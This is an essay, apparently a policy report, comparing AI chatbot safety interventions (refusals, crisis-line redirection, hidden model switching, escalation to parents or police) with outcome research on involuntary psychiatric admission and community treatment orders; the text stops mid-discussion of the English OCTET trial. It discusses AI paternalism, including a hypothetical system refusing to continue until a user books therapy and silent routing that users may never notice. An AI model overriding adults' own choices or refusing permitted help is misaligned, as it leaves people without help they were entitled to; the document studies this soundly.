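# What outcome studies of coerced and voluntary treatment imply for AI intervention policies

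## How AI systems intervene for a user's own good, and how clinics do

Paternalism is interfering with what a person does or can get, for that person's own good. Doctors have long practiced it, and the law in most countries lets psychiatrists treat some patients by force. In the last few years, AI chatbot companies have started building something similar into their products. A chatbot may decline a request, bring up a crisis line unprompted, or hand the conversation to a different model, and the company's stated reason is the user's welfare. Here, an *intervention* is anything an AI system does for a user's own good that the user did not ask for. An *override* is an intervention that goes against what the user has said they want.

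We mostly don't know whether these interventions help users. The companies have published figures on how often their models respond as intended, but much less on how users fare afterwards. Researchers in psychiatry, eating disorder care and addiction counselling have a longer record of following patients and comparing outcomes, both for people treated against their will and for people whom clinicians helped to make up their own minds. Those findings may apply to chatbots partly or hardly at all, depending on what produced each result.

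OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes an example of good behaviour that illustrates the milder end of intervention. A user has been writing to ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, for some time about aircraft that hover over the house. The user says the aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones, and begs for help making it stop. ChatGPT thanks the user, then tells them that no aircraft can take or insert a thought. It suggests calming exercises, such as naming five things in view and breathing slowly. It asks whether the user would feel okay talking to a mental health professional, a friend or relative, or a doctor, and mentions 988, the American crisis line. It offers to keep talking only after this.

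The user wanted an ally against the aircraft, but ChatGPT disagreed and listed other people to talk to. OpenAI's other example is even gentler. When a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people, ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to the good things people give, "not replace them".

People can have ordinary reasons for wanting to keep using a chatbot for emotional support. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 American adults who already did so at least once a week, and had eight of them keep a diary for four weeks. Several had lost access to therapy because of insurance trouble or a change of job. One could not afford $200, or even the reduced rate that an online therapy company offered. Another felt judged by any human listener, even when the listener was not judging. The sample is too small, and too limited to existing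 users, to show how common such reasons are, but the interviews do show a weakness in advising people to see a professional, since some of them have already tried.

### From a reminder to a phone call

The mildest intervention is a suggestion, such as ChatGPT's nudge to take a break during very long sessions, described in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Persuasion goes further because the system gives the user reasons, as in the reply about the aircraft. OpenAI also described a planned example in which someone who has not slept for two nights says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT would explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest before anything else.

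An AI system can refuse to give a user all or part of what they asked for. Since early 2023 OpenAI has trained its models not to provide instructions for self-harm, and separate software blocks replies that break the rules anyway. The company also trains its newer models to give a partial or high-level answer when the details could be unsafe. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable over a long conversation. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer it should not have given. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty.

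Redirection steers the user to another topic, another model or an outside service. ChatGPT refers users who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, the Samaritans in Britain, and an international directory of helplines elsewhere. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced in September 2025 that a slower "reasoning" model would take over when a conversation shows signs of acute distress. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported the company's explanation that this model applies safety guidelines more consistently. Some users objected strongly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. But someone who does not know that switching exists has little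 reason to ask. It is hard to say how strong an intervention this is, because the user loses nothing they can easily see and, for the same reason, may never get the chance to object.

When an AI system ends a conversation, the user loses a listener, and the system in effect refuses every further request in that conversation. Researchers have begun to study how people react to refusals.

The next step is escalation, which means telling someone outside the conversation. In September 2025, Axios reported, OpenAI promised to notify parents who had linked their account to a teenager's if its system detected acute distress. It was then considering an opt-in version for adults, the idea behind its current Trusted Contact feature. The last and strongest step is telling the authorities. In August 2025, OpenAI's human reviewers could refer a user to the police, but only over an imminent threat of serious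 physical harm to someone else. The company did not refer self-harm cases at the time, citing privacy.

### Pressure and compulsion in clinics

Axios contrasted that policy with the duty of a human therapist, who would have to report a client in danger of suicide, though the legal requirement varies by jurisdiction. Clinicians have a wider range of interventions than AI systems and have debated how to rank them for longer. In 2008, the psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum proposed a hierarchy that runs from persuasion through interpersonal leverage, inducement and threat to compulsion.

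Persuasion is reasoned advice that the patient can reject without penalty. Interpersonal leverage relies on a relationship, as when a patient takes her tablets because she likes her nurse and doesn't want to disappoint him. An inducement offers something extra, such as money for each injection the patient accepts. A threat is a proposal to take away something the patient could otherwise have counted on. Inducements and threats can look identical, so Szmukler and Appelbaum distinguish them by the patient's starting position. If a housing agency gives flats to people who agree to treatment, that is an inducement for a patient with no claim to a flat, but a threat to one who was already entitled to a flat.

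Pressure to stay in treatment is common. John Monahan and colleagues interviewed psychiatric outpatients in five American cities for a 2005 paper. In each city, between 44% and 59% of the patients said that someone had used housing, money, a criminal case or a court order to keep them in treatment.

The most coercive clinical interventions rely on legal authority. In an involuntary admission, a psychiatric hospital uses that authority to hold a person without their consent. A community treatment order legally requires a person to accept psychiatric treatment while living outside hospital. Many legal systems also allow hospital staff to give medication or food to a patient who resists.

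A chatbot can't do any of that, but it can withhold its own help or bring in people who can. Clinical and AI interventions are most alike at their least forceful, when both consist of talk.

### Whose choice it is

How much force an intervention uses is a separate question from what it overrides. John Stuart Mill gave the standard illustration in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought anyone may seize him and pull him back without any real infringement of his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the man knows the bridge is dangerous and still wants to cross, Mill would have us warn him and then let him cross.

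Philosophers, following Joel Feinberg, distinguish soft paternalism from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism overrides a choice that is not truly the person's own, for example because the person is misinformed, delirious or controlled by someone else. Hard paternalism overrides a person's own choice on the ground that it is a bad one. Among chatbot users, a sleepless driver who feels invincible is a fair candidate for soft paternalism. An adult who has tried two therapists, thought about it, and decided to talk to a chatbot instead is making their own choice, and a system that refused to continue until they booked an appointment would be practising hard paternalism. Soft paternalism has far fewer opponents, which makes it tempting to describe every unwise choice as not really the person's own.

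Clinicians' test of decision-making capacity guards against this to some extent. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person has capacity for a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, use or weigh it, and communicate their decision. The assessor must start by presuming capacity, and may not infer that a person lacks it merely because their decision is unwise. The test applies to one decision at a time, so the user who fears the aircraft might lack capacity for a decision that depends on that fear, such as whether to flee the house at night, and still be able to decide whether to ring a sister.

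A 1993 English case shows that a person can be seriously mentally ill and still have the capacity to refuse treatment. A 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia, a patient in a high-security hospital, had gangrene in his foot. He refused amputation, although a surgeon put his chance of surviving without it at about 15%. He also had the delusion that he had enjoyed a great career in medicine. The judge nevertheless found that he had understood, believed and weighed what the doctors told him about his leg, and barred the hospital from amputating without his written consent. By then, less drastic surgery had averted the immediate danger.

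In England, the Mental Health Act 1983 allows hospitals to detain people on the basis of mental disorder and risk, even if they have the capacity to refuse and do so. The law therefore permits hard paternalism for mental illness but not for a physical illness such as gangrene. As a result, the involuntary patients in an outcome study will often include both people who have capacity and people who lack it.

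### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that around 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap. Earlier that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put the number of weekly users at 800 million, which would make about 1.2 million people in the first group and 560,000 in the second. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and that 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania.

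These are estimates of signs in text, and nobody examined the people. OpenAI warned that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a lot, and that a system tuned to catch a useful share of the real cases will also flag people who are not in danger. Such a system still misses some people who are in danger. OpenAI has since worked on recognising risk that becomes clear only over time, so far for self-harm and harm to others.

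OpenAI reported large improvements alongside the prevalence figures. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated graders scored 91% of the new model's replies as compliant, up from 77% for the previous version. On psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the score rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o, an older model. These results measure whether replies match a description of what a reply should be, so a user could receive a fully compliant reply and be no better off. The clinicians also sometimes disagreed about what a good reply was. They reached the same verdict in 71% to 77% of cases, while choosing at random between the two possible verdicts would produce agreement about half the time.

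### The written rules on autonomy and wellbeing

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already included preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its aims. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model supports human agency when it leaves people better able to understand things, make their own choices and act on them. Care includes considering the situation of anyone the model's work affects.

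*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the OpenAI passage that bears most directly on paternalism. OpenAI writes that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model should still think about how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to reflect. In OpenAI's example of an angry email that the sender may come to regret, the model can raise that concern, but it may not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. At least on paper, this removes the temptation of soft paternalism, because believing that the user would agree after thinking about it no longer permits the model to do more than say so.

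OpenAI said in March 2026 that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It did not want that role because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults which users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection. The difficult case is a user whose judgment may be impaired at the moment they ask for something. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples teach little about hard cases because several considerations already settle the answers. That seems a fair criticism of the email example, because a person who is merely angry can read the warning, think again and press send, while the sleepless driver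 might not be able to think again. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published its equivalent in January 2026 and calls it a constitution. The company describes the document as a crucial part of how it trains Claude, but accepts that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. Anthropic asks Claude in the constitution to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to care about their wellbeing, including in the long term. If a user wants help with something legal that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. This comes close to ruling out hard paternalism, though "generally" leaves some room for it. Claude can also give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it, which resembles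 OpenAI's reply to the user who preferred AIs to people.

A business that builds a product on Claude cannot stop it from pointing users to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk. A user who only wants to talk can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided there are no signs of risk. Suggesting help is one of the mildest interventions on the scale, but the user's request no longer binds Claude once it detects danger, whether or not the danger is real.

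## Involuntary hospital admission: its effect on borderline cases

Most mental health laws permit involuntary admission on the assumption that it prevents harm. This assumption is hard to test because researchers cannot observe what would have happened to an admitted patient if they had stayed at home.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

*Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (Grossmann, Johansson and colleagues, 2025) followed all 72,275 patients discharged from involuntary care in Swedish hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Over a median follow-up of 4.4 years, 2,104 of them (2.9%) died by suicide. The suicide rate was highest in the first month after discharge, at 198 times that of the general population, and over five years it was still about 56 times as high.

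These numbers would look terrible for involuntary care even if it saved many lives. Swedish doctors may use compulsion only when a patient has a severe mental disorder, cannot do without psychiatric care, and either refuses it or is unable to consent. Such people are in grave danger before they are admitted. Comparing them with voluntary patients therefore introduces selection bias, a distortion that arises because the coerced patients were more ill to begin with. Suppose that, without treatment, a hospital's involuntary patients would die at four times the rate of its voluntary patients, and that admission halves the risk for the involuntary group but does not change it for the voluntary group. The involuntary patients would still die at twice the voluntary rate, and someone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that compulsion had doubled the risk.

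Comparing these patients with other psychiatric patients is of limited help. Over five years, their suicide rate was 3.77 times that of Swedish psychiatric outpatients and 1.57 times that of psychiatric inpatients. In the first month, it was no higher than that of inpatients in general, but roughly a quarter of that comparison group had also been in involuntary care, which narrows the difference between the two rates. Risk also tended to rise with the number of earlier involuntary stays. In a drug trial, a harm that grows with the dose would be fairly good evidence that the drug causes it, but here we would also expect this pattern if the most ill patients are admitted repeatedly.

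Grossmann and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and calendar year, and they state that their design cannot show what caused the deaths. National registers leave out much of what leads a doctor to detain someone, such as how the patient talked about the coming week. A 2026 review by the Norwegian Institute of Public Health had the same problem with compulsory admissions for substance use in Norway and Sweden. The risk of death was high, particularly just after discharge, but the reviewers could not tell how much the coercion contributed.

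A randomised trial would remove selection bias, because chance would make the two groups about equally ill. But Hofstad, Nyttingnes and colleagues reported in *Long term outcomes and causal modelling* (2023) that nobody had run one on compulsory hospitalisation. They doubt that trials will settle the question. Many ethics committees would not let researchers randomly send home half of a group of people who meet the legal criteria for detention. Clinicians with strong views may be unwilling to take part, and few trials have the resources to follow people for years.

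### Using disagreement between physicians

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) uses a natural experiment in place of a trial in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million residents. An involuntary admission there often begins when a relative or neighbour calls a county hotline, and an official decides whether the account is serious enough to justify an evaluation. Police officers and doctors can start an evaluation without this approval. The police then take the person to an emergency department, where a physician judges whether mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others.

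If the physician thinks the person meets the criteria for involuntary admission, the hospital can hold them for up to five days, and a court can extend the stay to 20 days or longer. Otherwise the person may leave, almost always with a referral to voluntary outpatient care. The study therefore compares hospitalisation with release plus an offer of help.

Patients mostly see whichever physician is free. Physicians who finish a case take the most urgent one on the list, and each patient must be evaluated within two hours of arrival. Emanuel and colleagues studied 16,630 evaluations by 424 physicians at 14 hospitals from June 2014 to the end of 2023. They included only first evaluations, because some hospitals try to match returning patients with a physician who knows them. They excluded children and people aged 65 or over, because relatives and specialists have more influence on those decisions.

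Physicians hospitalised 78% of these patients overall, but the rate for individual physicians was 64% at the 5th percentile and 93% at the 95th. Forty-six physicians hospitalised everyone they evaluated.

Disagreement between physicians can reveal the effect of hospitalisation. Suppose Dr A and Dr B work the same shifts and each evaluate 1,000 patients, of whom Dr A hospitalises 900 and Dr B 600. Chance determines which doctor each patient sees, so the two groups should be about equally ill. Within three months, 18 of Dr A's patients and 15 of Dr B's die by suicide or overdose. Both doctors would hospitalise the 600 most worrying patients and release the 100 least worrying, so those 700 get the same treatment and cannot explain the gap. The difference must come from the other 300, whom Dr A hospitalises and Dr B sends home. Three extra deaths among 300 patients is 1%, or 10 per 1,000.

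Emanuel and colleagues did the same kind of calculation with real data. They measured each physician's tendency to hospitalise from that physician's other cases, and compared physicians only within the same hospital and shift. Physicians whose tendency was 10 percentage points higher hospitalised about 83 more of every 1,000 patients, and about 0.8 more of every 1,000 died by suicide or overdose. Dividing 0.8 by 83 gives roughly 1%. Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate. The "instrument" is which physician happened to be free, which affects the patient's treatment but doesn't depend on how ill the patient is.

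The estimate applies only to judgment-call cases, meaning people whom some qualified assessors would treat against their will and others would not. Emanuel and colleagues put about 43% of the people evaluated in this group. No one can identify the individual patients in it, but researchers can estimate the group's average traits from the same data. Of the judgment-call patients, 66% were men, compared with 55% of everyone evaluated, and about half had been to an emergency department before, compared with 30% overall. They were also more likely to have been referred by a relative. Among patients with recorded diagnoses, a slightly smaller share of the judgment-call group had a serious mental illness.

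These calculations are valid only if the physicians had similar patients. Emanuel and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, sex, earlier emergency visits and the reported concern predicted what kind of physician a patient got. These traits did not predict the kind of physician (p = 0.25), although they did predict who went to hospital.

The physicians also need to differ more in how readily they hospitalise people than in which people they hospitalise. If Dr A readily hospitalised patients who threatened others but not those at risk of suicide, and Dr B did the reverse, each would detain patients whom the other released, and there would be no single group of borderline patients. In the county's records, physicians who hospitalised a larger share of one kind of patient tended to hospitalise a larger share of other kinds too. The correlations were modest, between about 0.2 and 0.4,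 which may partly reflect noise, since the average physician saw only 39 of these patients.

The hardest assumption to check is that the emergency physician affects a patient's later life only through the decision to hospitalise. This seems reasonable for hospitalised patients, because other doctors decide their treatment and length of stay. It is more doubtful for patients who go home, because a physician who dislikes detaining people might also be better at calming them down, contacting their family, or planning a safe return home. In that case, some of the apparent harm of hospitalisation would actually reflect the benefit of a good discharge.

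### Deaths and violent crime charges

Of 1,000 judgment-call patients who go home, about 11 die by suicide or overdose within three months. If physicians hospitalise the same 1,000, about 21 die this way, and the number charged with a violent crime rises from about 33 to about 59. The increase in charges is striking because people on a locked ward have less opportunity to commit crimes outside it, which by itself should lower the number slightly.

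The standard errors imply a wide range, between 2 and 18 extra deaths per 1,000 and between 4 and 48 extra charges. Deaths were also rare. About 0.4% of all the patients who went home, or roughly 15 out of 3,721, died by suicide or overdose within three months, so a few more or fewer deaths could noticeably shift the estimate.

Emanuel and colleagues repeated the analysis in many ways. The increase in violent crime charges held up well, ranging from 17 to 46 per 1,000. The increase in deaths was less robust. In three versions it shrank to between 5 and 7 per 1,000 and was no longer statistically significant. One of those versions counted every death by suicide or overdose, whereas the main estimate sets aside people who already faced a criminal charge, since jail might have prevented a death. A doubling of deaths is therefore the middle of a wide range of estimates.

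A crime leads to a charge only if an arresting officer and a prosecutor both think the evidence is good enough, and they might treat a known psychiatric patient differently. Among patients whom the police had referred, hospitalisation made no difference to violent charges. Emanuel and colleagues suspect that officers arrest some of the people whom physicians decline to hospitalise, which would hide an effect in that group.

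A simple comparison of everyone who went to hospital with everyone who went home shows no significant difference in deaths or violent charges. This is surprising, because selection bias of the Swedish kind should make hospitalisation look more harmful in the simple comparison than in the careful one. Hospitalisation may help the clear-cut cases and hurt the judgment calls, so that the two effects roughly cancel in the average. Or physicians may be hospitalising people who were at lower risk to begin with. Emanuel and colleagues raise both possibilities but cannot tell which is right, because their design has no comparison group for the clear-cut cases.

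### What might cause the harm

The clearest evidence is about work. Patients can rarely call their employer before being admitted, and many employers treat several days' unexplained absence as quitting. Among patients whose cases were judgment calls, hospitalisation lowered earnings by about $1,130 in the quarter after the evaluation. Comparable patients who went home earned an average of only about $1,990 that quarter, counting those without a job. The loss was similar in the following quarter and smaller after that. These figures come from state records that covered fewer than half of the patients.

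Lost earnings probably don't fully explain the extra deaths. Patients who stayed five days or less had no significant loss of earnings, but the estimate for that group was still about 14 extra deaths per 1,000. The subgroup is small and the estimate is only weakly significant. Even so, if unemployment caused most of the extra deaths, we would expect fewer of them among short-stay patients.

Some patients seem to have lost their housing as well. Of 1,000 judgment-call patients who had not used a homeless shelter in the past year, about 12 would use one within a month if sent home, compared with 27 if hospitalised. This difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level. A housemate might not want someone back whom a doctor has officially declared dangerous, and a tenant without wages might fall behind on rent. Losing a job or a room in this way depends on being absent for days.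 A chatbot that refuses a request or mentions a crisis line does not take anyone away from work or home, but an escalation that ends in admission could.

The harm may start earlier, when the police arrive and take someone to be evaluated. The hotline allowed a test of this because callers reach an official at random, and officials' approval rates for evaluations range from 73% of calls to 95%. Emanuel and colleagues used this variation as they had used the variation among physicians. They found no significant effect of evaluation on deaths or violent charges, but the result was too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or substantial benefit. The best estimate was 6 extra deaths per 1,000, give or take about 29. Of all the findings from Allegheny County, this one is the closest to escalation by an AI system, which also begins with a worried report to somebody who can act on it.

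Loss of trust may also help explain the harm. Emanuel and colleagues heard many stories of patients who cut ties, or tried to, with the person who had reported them. If family rifts caused the harm, it should be concentrated among patients whose relatives had made the call, but the estimated harm appeared about as large for patients referred by others. This evidence is indirect at best. County records don't record how patients felt, and other researchers have linked perceived coercion, meaning how strongly a person feels they had no say, to later suicide attempts.

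Lost drug tolerance is another possible cause of the extra deaths, but probably not the main one. Someone who uses no drugs for a week in hospital loses tolerance, which makes a return to drug use more dangerous. If this were the main cause, the extra deaths should occur mostly soon after discharge and among people with a history of drug problems. Instead, the gap in deaths widened from 10 per 1,000 at three months to 24 per 1,000 at a year, and it was statistically significant among patients without a diagnosed substance use disorder. Lower tolerance would not explain the charges for violent crimes either.

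There was little sign that hospitalisation got people into longer-term treatment. About 47% of judgment-call patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, would use outpatient care after going home, and hospitalisation raised that by a statistically insignificant 3 percentage points. Nor did it significantly increase the use of case management or intensive community teams, or the collection of antipsychotic prescriptions. This doesn't explain why anyone would be worse off, but it removes one of the main ways a short stay could have made up for the disruption it caused.

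Emanuel and colleagues mention other possibilities they could not test: medical debt, living alongside other very ill people, and the difficulty of returning to one's own routine after hospital staff have decided when one eats and sleeps.

### Which patients the result covers

These results do not show that involuntary admission is harmful in general, because patients whom every physician would hospitalise do not affect the estimate, as Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy caution in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”*. They do conclude that the county overuses involuntary hospitalisation under its current practices. The evidence comes from physicians' first evaluations of adults under 65 in one county.

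The county's admission practices also matter. In March 2012 a mentally ill man whom medical staff had considered sending for another evaluation killed two people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital. Hospital administrators told Emanuel and colleagues that physicians often feel pressure from the community to hospitalise. More generally, the 2026 review *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes institutions that use risk assessments mainly to manage their own liability and admit patients who may gain little from hospitalisation.

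A borderline patient is probably less ill where physicians hospitalise nearly four in five of the people they evaluate than where they hospitalise one in three. The second patient might well benefit from admission. Findings about borderline cases are therefore good evidence for moving a threshold slightly, in a hospital or perhaps in an AI system, but they become less useful the further the threshold moves.

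### Veterans after a suicide attempt

In *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors*, Ross, Bossarte and colleagues (2024) analysed clear-cut and borderline cases together. Their data covered 196,610 visits by American veterans to emergency departments or urgent care between 2010 and 2015. All the veterans had suicidal thoughts or had recently attempted suicide, and doctors hospitalised them after 71.5% of the visits. The researchers used machine learning to adjust for differences between patients, drawing on health records and data about where they lived.

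On average, the estimated risk of a suicide attempt in the next year, fatal or not, was almost the same with hospitalisation (11.9%) as without it (12.0%). But among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day, hospitalisation was associated with a risk 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points lower, depending on the diagnosis. Among those who had attempted suicide two to seven days earlier, or had only had suicidal thoughts, there was mostly no association.

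Ross and colleagues also predicted the effect for each patient. Hospitalisation was associated with a lower risk for 28.1% of them and a higher risk for 24.0%. They estimated that a rule based on these predictions could reduce suicide attempts by 16% and hospitalisations by 13%.

These results are open to selection bias because the study had nothing like the random assignment in Allegheny County. The researchers acknowledge this bias among seven limitations reported by HMP Global Learning Network. Doctors presumably hospitalised the veterans who seemed most suicidal, which would make hospitalisation look worse than it was. The benefit after a very recent attempt appeared despite this, so it is fairly credible and may be an underestimate. The apparent harm to 24.0% of the veterans is less credible, because some of them may have been more ill than their records showed.

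Hospitalisation may help in obvious emergencies and harm in doubtful ones, which would reconcile the two American studies, but the Allegheny cases do not divide neatly into those two groups. An attempted suicide was among the reported concerns for 59% of the judgment-call patients, compared with 51% of everyone evaluated, and Emanuel and colleagues did not separate attempts by how recent they were. The veterans were also a different population, 90% male with a median age of 53, and the analysis of their outcomes was not restricted to involuntary stays.

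*Psychiatric Hospital Admission and Later Mental Health, Crime, and Labor Market Outcomes*, a study from Denmark's Rockwool Foundation, relies instead on chance variation in how full the hospital was in the weeks before a patient's first contact with it. Admission substantially reduced crime and self-harm in the short run, whereas in Allegheny County violent charges rose within the first month. In the long run, admission led to more readmissions and weaker ties to the labour market, which is closer to the Allegheny County finding on earnings.

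The short-run results may be opposite because the borderline patients differed. When admission depends on whether a bed is free, borderline patients are people doctors might have liked to admit if they had the space, and many of them presumably wanted to be admitted. The borderline patients in Pennsylvania were people whom some physicians saw no need to detain.

### Norwegian areas with high and low compulsion

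*The relationship between area levels of involuntary psychiatric care and patient outcomes* (Nyttingnes, Šaltytė Benth and colleagues, 2023) compares the 69 areas served by Norway's community mental health centres. In 2015 the number of people under compulsion, in hospital or outside it, ranged from 92 to 338 per 100,000 adults aged 18 to 65. Age, sex and level of urbanisation explained 70.5% of the variation between local authorities. After adjustment for these, the rate in the highest area was still about two and a half times the rate in the lowest.

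If compulsion protects people, patients should do worse in areas that use it less. Before running their analysis, Nyttingnes and colleagues registered five possible signs of this: more deaths among people with severe mental disorders, more days in hospital, faster progression to involuntary care, a growing number of people with severe diagnoses, and more suicides. They found none of them. Of 19,724 patients with severe mental disorders, 739 died over four years, and death rates did not differ significantly between high-use and low-use areas. The use of compulsion explained only about 1% of the variation in suicide rates between areas.

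The high-use areas had more residents with severe diagnoses, but not nearly enough to account for their greater use of compulsion. For every 20 additional people under compulsion, there were about 15 additional people with a severe disorder. Since only around a third of people with such disorders are under compulsion in a given year, it would take about 60 to explain the 20. Some areas probably have a lower threshold for compulsion, although differences in how doctors diagnose could also contribute.

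Still, the absence of worse outcomes is weaker evidence than it seems, because most patients would get the same treatment in any area. Moving from the area with the least compulsion to the area with the most would change the legal status of at most about three in ten people with severe mental disorders. If compulsion caused 10 extra deaths per 1,000 people affected, as in Allegheny County, this would add about 3 deaths per 1,000 patients to the 37 per 1,000 who died over the four years, an increase of about 8%. The study's margin of error, for a slightly larger gap in compulsion, ran from 39% fewer deaths to 30% more, so it could have missed a harm as large as the one in Allegheny County, or an equally large benefit.

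The Norwegian data also do not cover harm to other people, and Norway uses compulsion a lot by international standards, so its low-use areas might count as average elsewhere. Still, the comparison suggests that services can use considerably less compulsion than their neighbours without an obvious disaster among their patients. Some may do so by offering better voluntary care, which the researchers could not measure.

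Hofstad and colleagues plan to get closer to cause and effect by using the differences between Norwegian services, much as Emanuel and colleagues used the differences between physicians. They describe a "grey zone" between patients whom hardly anyone would detain and patients whom nearly everyone would. They compare being in this zone to a lottery, because whether patients are detained can depend on which side of a service boundary they live. The grey zone seems to be large. According to *Controversies*, a project page from Helse Bergen, the hospital trust running the research, nearly 40% of people referred for compulsory admission are not admitted against their will once they reach the hospital. The planned outcomes include deaths, injuries, crime and employment over several years, which would show whether the losses in Pennsylvania last. In November 2025 the trust still described this analysis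 as planned.

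## Compulsory treatment outside hospital

The Allegheny County study compared patients on a locked ward with patients at home, so it could not separate the effect of compulsion from the effect of missing a week's work. Studies of community treatment orders come closer to isolating the effect of compulsion. Patients under an order live at home, as voluntary patients do, and may see the same nurse and take the same tablets, so the main difference is what happens if they refuse treatment.

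### How an order works

English law lets a psychiatrist and a second professional, usually a social worker, impose a community treatment order on a patient who is leaving hospital after an involuntary admission. Both must believe that without supervision the patient is highly likely to relapse and be readmitted involuntarily. *Community treatment orders for patients with psychosis (OCTET)* (Burns, Rugkåsa et al., 2013) explains that an order can require the patient to take medication, live at a particular address and attend regular assessments. Nobody may give the medication by force outside hospital. If the patient stops taking it, the psychiatrist can recall them to hospital for up to 72 hours, then either send them home or revoke the order, which returns them to ordinary detention. The first order lasts up to six months. Clinicians can renew it for another six months and after that for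 a year at a time, and either the psychiatrist or a tribunal can end it early.

In the United States, a judge makes the order. By 2024, according to Jones, in *Assisted Outpatient Treatment*, 48 states and the District of Columbia allowed such orders, typically for 90 to 180 days at a time. In North Carolina, if a patient refuses treatment, the clinician can ask law enforcement officers to bring the patient to a clinic, where staff try to persuade them to accept treatment and assess whether they need to be in hospital. Staff cannot force medication on them. But much of an order's force comes from what the patient expects to happen. Swartz, Swanson and colleagues (2001), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Outpatient Commitment in North Carolina*, mention an earlier study in which patients believed that the law did require them to take their medication, and that refusing could bring strong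 sanctions.

### The three randomised trials

Researchers have managed to run randomised trials of these orders, which nobody has done for involuntary admission. There have been three.

Steadman, Gounis and colleagues (2001), in *Assessing the New York City Involuntary Outpatient Commitment Pilot Program*, studied 142 patients leaving Bellevue Hospital. They randomly assigned 78 to a court order plus an enhanced package of services, and 64 to the same package without the order. The package included a discharge plan that the patient helped to write, a case manager, and a team that monitored the arrangements. Over 11 months, 51% of the court-order group and 42% of the comparison group returned to hospital. Police arrested 18% and 16% respectively, none for a violent crime. Neither difference was statistically significant. The median time in hospital was 43 days with an order and 101 days without,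 but in a trial this small that difference could easily have arisen by chance.

The New York orders were also weakly enforced. The police were supposed to pick up patients who stopped treatment, but they had misgivings about the job, and no procedure for it existed until the trial was over. Staff sometimes warned patients that they would end up back at Bellevue, but the two groups still felt about equally coerced. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the effects of enforced orders.

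In North Carolina, sheriffs' officers could bring in patients who were under an order for compulsory outpatient treatment. Researchers there randomly assigned 264 patients either to remain under an order or to be exempt from any order for a year, and everyone got a case manager. They did not randomize patients with a recent history of serious violence, because releasing them from their orders seemed unsafe. A simple comparison found no significant difference in how often the two groups returned to hospital, but a month-by-month analysis that adjusted for patients' characteristics found lower odds of readmission in the group with orders.

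Supporters of orders most often cite a result for only part of the order group, the patients whose orders continued beyond the initial period. These patients had about 57% fewer admissions than the comparison group and spent 20 fewer days in hospital. The benefit was clearest among those who also saw mental health staff at least three times a month.

Patients were assigned to orders at random, but clinicians and judges chose which orders to extend. If psychiatrists mostly extended the orders of patients who were going to do well anyway, the extended group would look healthy even if the orders did nothing. Swartz and colleagues think the bias ran the other way, because the law allowed an extension only for someone who would predictably stop treatment and become dangerous, and patients who had taken their medication most reliably before the trial were less likely to get one. Burns, Yeeles and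 colleagues (2015), in *Effect of increased compulsion on readmission to hospital*, raise the opposite worry about studies of long orders, that clinicians keep stable patients on orders because they credit the orders with the stability. Both could be true of a patient who was difficult before the trial and settled down early in it. No trial has randomised the length of orders, which would be necessary to find out.

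The English trial, OCTET, is the largest of the three and the least prone to bias. Its 336 patients were all in hospital involuntarily with a psychotic illness, and their clinicians considered them suitable for supervision outside hospital. Half went home on an order and half on "Section 17 leave", an older arrangement for trial periods at home, usually short, during which the hospital can recall the patient. The median patient spent 183 days in the community under the initial order, compared with 8 days on leave.

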